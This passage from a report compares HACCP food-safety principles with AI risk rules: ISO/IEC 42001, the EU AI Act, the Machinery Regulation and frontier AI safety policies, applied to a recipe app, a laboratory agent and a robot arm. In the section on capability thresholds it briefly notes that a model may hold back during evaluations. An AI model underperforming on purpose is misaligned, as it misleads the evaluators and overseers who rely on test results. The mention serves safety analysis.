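A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a working procedure for dealing with risk, but not that a specific limit, such as 51 °C for acetone, is right. ISO's food safety standard, ISO 22000, combines a management system like that of ISO/IEC 42001 with HACCP. An AI operator could likewise include a HACCP-style plan in its ISO/IEC 42001 system.

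### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

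The risk management duties are in Article 9, and the European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate those risks, and the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. look for further risks in the data it collects after release
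4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified

The misuse duty in Article 9 is broader than the Codex rule about dry soup mix, which covers only unintended uses that the maker knows about. A company that offers a free text box could hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen users typing in cleaning products.

Article 9 also ranks the measures. The provider should first remove a risk through design if technically feasible, then control what remains, and then inform and train the deployer. A cap on the heater's temperature would therefore come before a warning in the manual. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk must be acceptable.

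None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

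Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company launches a high-risk system in early 2027 and replaces its model in 2028, the company and the regulator may disagree about whether this is a significant design change. HACCP does not exempt older products, and any change that could affect safety calls for a review of the plan.

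### Machines that contain AI

Robot makers have an earlier deadline, because the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to remove or reduce them by design before relying on guards and warnings. It also covers injuries from very hot parts or materials, which is the danger in case (c).

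The regulation has extra requirements for machines whose control systems learn or change their own behaviour. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The movement space requirement is more specific than anything in Article 9, and it works much like a critical limit because an engineer can define the space in centimetres and the motion controller can check every path against it.

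Machines used to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Since the Digital Omnibus, they no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical obligations directly, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the standards for the AI Act, most of which don't exist yet.

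### Safety policies at the largest AI companies

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have their own policies for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model could do or help a person do. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

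The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

Governments have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to defining measurable tiers for each severe risk they identify.

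### The seven principles side by side

In this table, "required" means that a company within a document's scope must do something. For ISO/IEC 42001, this means a company that wants a certificate, and for a frontier policy, the company that wrote it. The AI Act column covers high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. The ratings are original analysis.

| HACCP principle | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Frontier policies |
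|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse hazards | Advised | Required | Required | Required | Required for severe harm only |
| 2. Choose critical control points | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Set critical limits | Absent | Absent | Absent, but tests need thresholds | Required in part (movement space) | Absent, but most have capability thresholds |
| 4. Monitor | Advised | Required | Required | Required for high-risk AI by August 2028 | Most require repeated evaluations |
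| 5. Write corrective actions in advance | Advised | Absent, but the company must correct failures | Absent, but deployers must suspend unsafe use | Required in part (emergency stop) | Most set conditions for a halt |
| 6. Validate and verify | Advised | Required | Required | Required | Most require tests before release |
| 7. Keep records | Advised | Required | Required | Required | Varies |

Like HACCP, the frameworks include hazard analysis, testing and record keeping. They differ most from HACCP on its second principle, because none of them requires a company to pick the step at which it must control each hazard. A provider could respond to the risk of a bursting vial by training the model better, adding a paragraph to the manual and having a chemist review procedures. All three measures are reasonable, but the Codex decision tree would make the team ask what happens if they all fail,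 which would lead it to the check at the heater.

Under Article 9, the provider chooses the thresholds for its tests, much as a food producer chooses its own critical limits under HACCP. But the food producer has much more information to base its limits on. It can look up how long *Listeria* survives at 70 °C, and New Zealand's food ministry has published a six-log target. A provider has no comparable table of acceptable failure rates for laboratory agents.

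The numerical thresholds in Article 9 would be part of validation in HACCP. For example, a provider might decide that an agent may send an unsafe heater command no more than once in 100,000 commands, and confirm this with about 300,000 tests that produce no unsafe commands. Once the agent is running, a chemist can't use that threshold to judge whether a particular command is unsafe, but can check the command against a maximum temperature for the solvent.

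Many frontier AI thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft's policy uses them because they offer flexibility while the science is still developing, whereas xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows how to measure a danger, but it also lets a company decide just before a launch that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

The required response is also vaguer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk. The laboratory's manager must then decide whether one strange command is reason enough. OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model above the "High" threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also a judgement. In a HACCP plan, a reading of 52 °C means that the power goes off, without anyone first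 having to judge whether the risk is serious enough.

HACCP depends on good measurements, which don't exist for many AI risks. A rule that blocked the release of any model that scored 80% or more on a biology exam would be clear and easy to enforce, but the score might be a poor indicator of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If no measure tracks a hazard closely, careful judgement is better than a precise limit on a poorly related measure.

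Independent checks vary across HACCP, the AI Act and frontier AI policies. Codex requires the verifier to be someone other than the person who monitors, and in many countries government inspectors also visit. The AI Act requires an outside body to assess some high-risk systems in regulated products, but only certain biometric systems among those on its list of sensitive uses. All twelve frontier policies include some form of accountability, which may be an internal board or a promise to explore outside review.

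### What a model could do and what a process is doing

Capability thresholds and critical limits are easy to confuse because crossing either one triggers a response. A capability threshold applies to what a model could do if someone tried to get the most out of it, whereas a critical limit applies to what a particular process is doing at the moment.

A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses uses both ideas. Before work starts, it chooses a containment level based on what the virus could do if it escaped. During the work, a gauge shows whether the air pressure in the room is low enough to keep air from flowing out. The laboratory needs this containment even when the virus is inactive in a freezer, and a faulty fan matters even if the virus has never infected anyone.

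For the laboratory agent in case (b), the model's developer tests the model before release and might find that it can help a novice with a known chemical threat. If so, the developer adds safeguards for every customer. The model will normally stay above that capability threshold because its knowledge persists, whereas the heating block can go from 45 °C to 52 °C and back in one afternoon.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the other. A weak model with no knowledge of weapons can still heat sealed acetone to 90 °C, and a model far above OpenAI's threshold might run the block at 45 °C for years without a deviation. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold does involve laboratory equipment, since one way to reach it is for a model connected to tools to complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. But this criterion still describes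 what the model and equipment could do together, and doesn't require anyone to monitor what a particular laboratory is making.

A temperature check against a critical limit fails if the thermometer reads too low or is in the wrong place, while a capability test fails if it doesn't bring out the model's full ability, for example because the testers prompt the model badly or the model holds back. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a commitment to test in a way that avoids underestimating the model. Users may find better ways to use a model months after its release, so a test result can become too low even if the model hasn't changed.

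Unlike HACCP, capability thresholds prompt a developer to add safeguards before anyone can copy dangerous instructions and follow them elsewhere. HACCP's limits deal with hazards too ordinary for a frontier policy. For example, losing an eye to flying glass is a serious injury, but it would not meet a threshold for catastrophic harm.

### How four older industries set thresholds

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan of the think tank International Center for Future Generations compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation.

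All four industries use some numerical limits, but in different ways. In the United States, a nuclear operator must show that damage to a reactor's core is likely less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radiation less than once in a million years. France's limit for core damage is ten times lower. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and requires operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. American aviation rules require that a critical system fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its harms, so they may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

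For food, Behrens and Özcan describe HACCP plans, maximum levels of pesticide residue and acceptable daily intakes of chemicals. They conclude that in all four industries, governments define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. AI companies largely defined acceptable risk for themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice.

HACCP fits that conclusion only partly. A government sets the maximum pesticide residue, but the patty factory picks its own control points and critical limits and defends them to an inspector. It is therefore normal for a company to write its own safety plan, but the AI companies had no inspector with the power to reject theirs.

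The nuclear numbers also differ from HACCP's limits in that no instrument measures them directly. Engineers calculate the yearly chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and operators keep temperatures and pressures within set limits so that the calculation stays valid. A laboratory agent could have the same two layers. The provider's tests would support a claim about how often the agent sends unsafe commands, and the check at the heater would screen each command as it arrived.

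The comparison describes AI policies as they stood in October 2024, and some of it is out of date. At that time, OpenAI's published assessment of its o1 model showed that an outside evaluator hadn't had enough time to finish its tests. If a model could give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to someone with basic scientific training, Anthropic's policy was to halt both development and release, while OpenAI's was to halt release but continue development.

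Since then, California has legally required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the EU has introduced its code of practice. Behrens and Özcan also wrote that the policies dealt only with a model's first release, but METR's later comparison found that evaluations typically take place during training, before release and after it. The inversion remains, however, because a Californian developer still sets the thresholds it must keep to.

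Behrens and Özcan argue that no calculation can settle how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on what people gain from the technology. Food safety standards involve the same kind of choice, such as accepting one surviving bacterium in a million. HACCP is a method for meeting such a target reliably, but society has to choose the target some other way.

### What HACCP leaves out

HACCP addresses physical harm to people, but AI systems can do many other kinds of harm. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a provider has to consider whether a hiring system discriminates against women. A HACCP plan for the same system would be blank, because the system poses no physical hazard. NIST's profile also covers bias and privacy, and ISO/IEC 42001 includes effects on society.

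Discrimination can matter even when the harm is physical. Suppose the robot arm's sensor misses one person in 1,000 overall, which the team accepts. If 1% of the people who pass the arm use wheelchairs and the sensor misses one in 50 of them, wheelchair users face twenty times the average risk. Those misses add only one in 5,000 to the overall rate, so the total would still look acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups. Codex also has producers consider vulnerable consumers, such as hospital patients, but it includes no method for detecting whether a sensor works worse for some people than for others.

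HACCP can conflict with privacy. A HACCP team wants as many readings and records as it can get, and the easiest way to investigate a burn is to keep all the video from the kitchen. The people who work there might reasonably object, but a plan that covers only burns gives the team no reason to delete anything.

HACCP also helps little with a model that has no fixed use, because nobody can complete a hazard analysis for it. Under frontier policies, developers avoid this problem by starting from a few very bad outcomes and checking whether the model could contribute to any of them, whatever its usual use. NVIDIA's policy is a partial exception and is closer to a hazard analysis, because its risk categories also depend on a model's intended use and level of autonomy.

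A HACCP plan would add detail that the AI frameworks lack. A risk file for the robot arm could state, perhaps correctly, that the remaining risk of burns is low and acceptable. A HACCP plan for the same arm has to specify the minimum distance, how often the sensor measures it, what the arm does with the pan when someone comes too close, and who tests all this each morning. A reader can then check these details in the kitchen.

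A separate HACCP plan takes time, and a small company may not welcome another set of documents. It can reduce the work by using one hazard list for all of them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act refers to the remaining risk from "each hazard", so the company could take the entries on bodily harm from its HACCP worksheet and add those on rights and privacy.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

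Each business in the food chain usually has its own HACCP plan and passes information to the next business through labels and specifications. AI companies depend on each other more closely. For example, the operator of a laboratory agent may use a model that it can't inspect and that the model's supplier can change.

The AI Act deals with this more thoroughly than HACCP does. The provider of a high-risk system has to design and test it, and give the deployer the information needed to use it safely. The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer has to tell workers before using such a system on them.

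The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Without the authority to stop a run, a technician can't do much about a bad command. But human reviewers miss so many errors that a laboratory shouldn't substitute human oversight for a control at the heater.

The Act also places a duty on companies further up the supply chain, which the Digital Omnibus spelled out. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate by handing over technical documents, explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. Codex expects a flour mill to pass on very similar information.

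The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier could put that restriction in every contract. An operator that needs to know how a model fails should therefore read the contract before building anything, and choose another supplier if necessary.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or tool for it. The agreement has to cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. It could also cover notice of model updates, which a HACCP-style plan needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

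### The rules applied to the three cases

The laws cover the robot arm in case (c) most fully. If a restaurant uses it, the manufacturer has to meet the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 and further requirements for high-risk AI by August 2028. The AI system that plans the arm's path is probably a safety component. Under the Digital Omnibus, software for automation or convenience doesn't normally count as one, but it does if its failure would endanger people, and moving a pan of hot oil along a bad path clearly could.

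The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and the provider's duties to monitor and report. The deployer's duties in Article 26 aren't among them, so the restaurant wouldn't have the AI Act's specific duties to monitor the arm or suspend its use, though it would still have an employer's general duty to keep staff safe. A home cook with the same arm wouldn't have even that duty. Some household appliances also fall under other product laws instead of the Machinery Regulation.

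Whether these laws cover the laboratory agent in case (b) depends on what the laboratory does. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in a laboratory. A system that a university builds for its own research could be exempt from both. A drug company that uses a similar agent in production couldn't rely on the research exemption, but its agent would be high-risk only if it was part of a regulated product or had a listed use. In Europe and the United States, employers also have to protect laboratory staff from hazardous chemicals, whether a person or an agent wrote the procedure. Those rules weren't written with AI agents in mind, but they give the laboratory a good reason to put a limit on the heater.

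The recipe app in case (a) has the least coverage. Cooking advice isn't on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, and the app isn't part of a regulated product, so Article 9 doesn't apply. The customer has no duties either, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Frontier policies cover mass harm, and the harm from an undercooked chicken thigh is far below their thresholds. Food law requires a European supermarket to have HACCP-based procedures for the chicken it sells, but a recipe isn't food, so those procedures needn't cover what its app tells people to do with the chicken.

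The AI Act requires the app's provider to mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, but it doesn't require a chicken recipe to include the temperature the meat should reach. The marking requirement took effect on 2 December for apps that were on the market before August 2026.
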